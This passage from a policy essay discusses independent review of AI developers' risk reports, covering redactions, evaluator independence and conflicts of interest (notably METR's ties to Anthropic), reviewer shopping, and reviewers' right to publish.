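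The reviewer should also state whether the secret material matters to the verdict. METR did this in its pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies had no further redacted information that was important to its conclusions. Readers who trust METR therefore don't have to guess whether a company removed a decisive fact.

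### Who pays, who chooses and who may publish

A private verdict requires the public to trust the reviewer instead of the developer, so the reviewer's independence matters a great deal. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which states that AI companies should not own or govern their evaluators or have other significant business with them. It also states that evaluators should accept no payment that depends on their findings, keep full editorial control, and disclose what access they had.

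These conditions would rule out the worst conflicts, but even a fixed fee can influence an evaluator that wants the developer to hire it again. Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't hold its shares or depend on it financially. Accenture may be a difficult case under the letter's condition about other business, because it announced a multi-year commercial partnership with Anthropic in December 2025.

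METR has social as well as financial ties to AI companies. It has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to the companies' employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no. He argues that an accountant with ties as close as those of some METR staff would have to withdraw from an audit. He also thinks METR has too few people and no power over Anthropic that the company couldn't take away. The point about power is the most serious, because a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor. The complaint about social ties is also fair, but METR's criticism of the staff survey is some evidence that the ties haven't made it timid.

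The choice of reviewer matters even if every reviewer is honest. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026) notes that the two companies are selecting their own evaluators. If each reviewer has a 10% chance of wrongly approving an unsafe filter, and their mistakes are independent, a developer that privately asks three of them has a 27% chance of getting at least one approval. It could then publish only the favourable findings. The developer could avoid suspicion of doing this by naming its reviewers before they start and publishing all their findings.

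Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has a say in choosing outside reviewers of Risk Reports. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not asked for a review of the August 2026 report, and thought it should ask for one next time.

The reviewer's right to publish may matter most. Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could redact sensitive information from METR's review of its February report, and METR could disclose any redactions. Anthropic could also have blocked the review entirely. It did neither, and it let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so readers would have noticed if the review had never appeared. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not a general veto. Until agreements change, a developer can suppress an unfavourable review, and the public will find out only if it knew to expect one.
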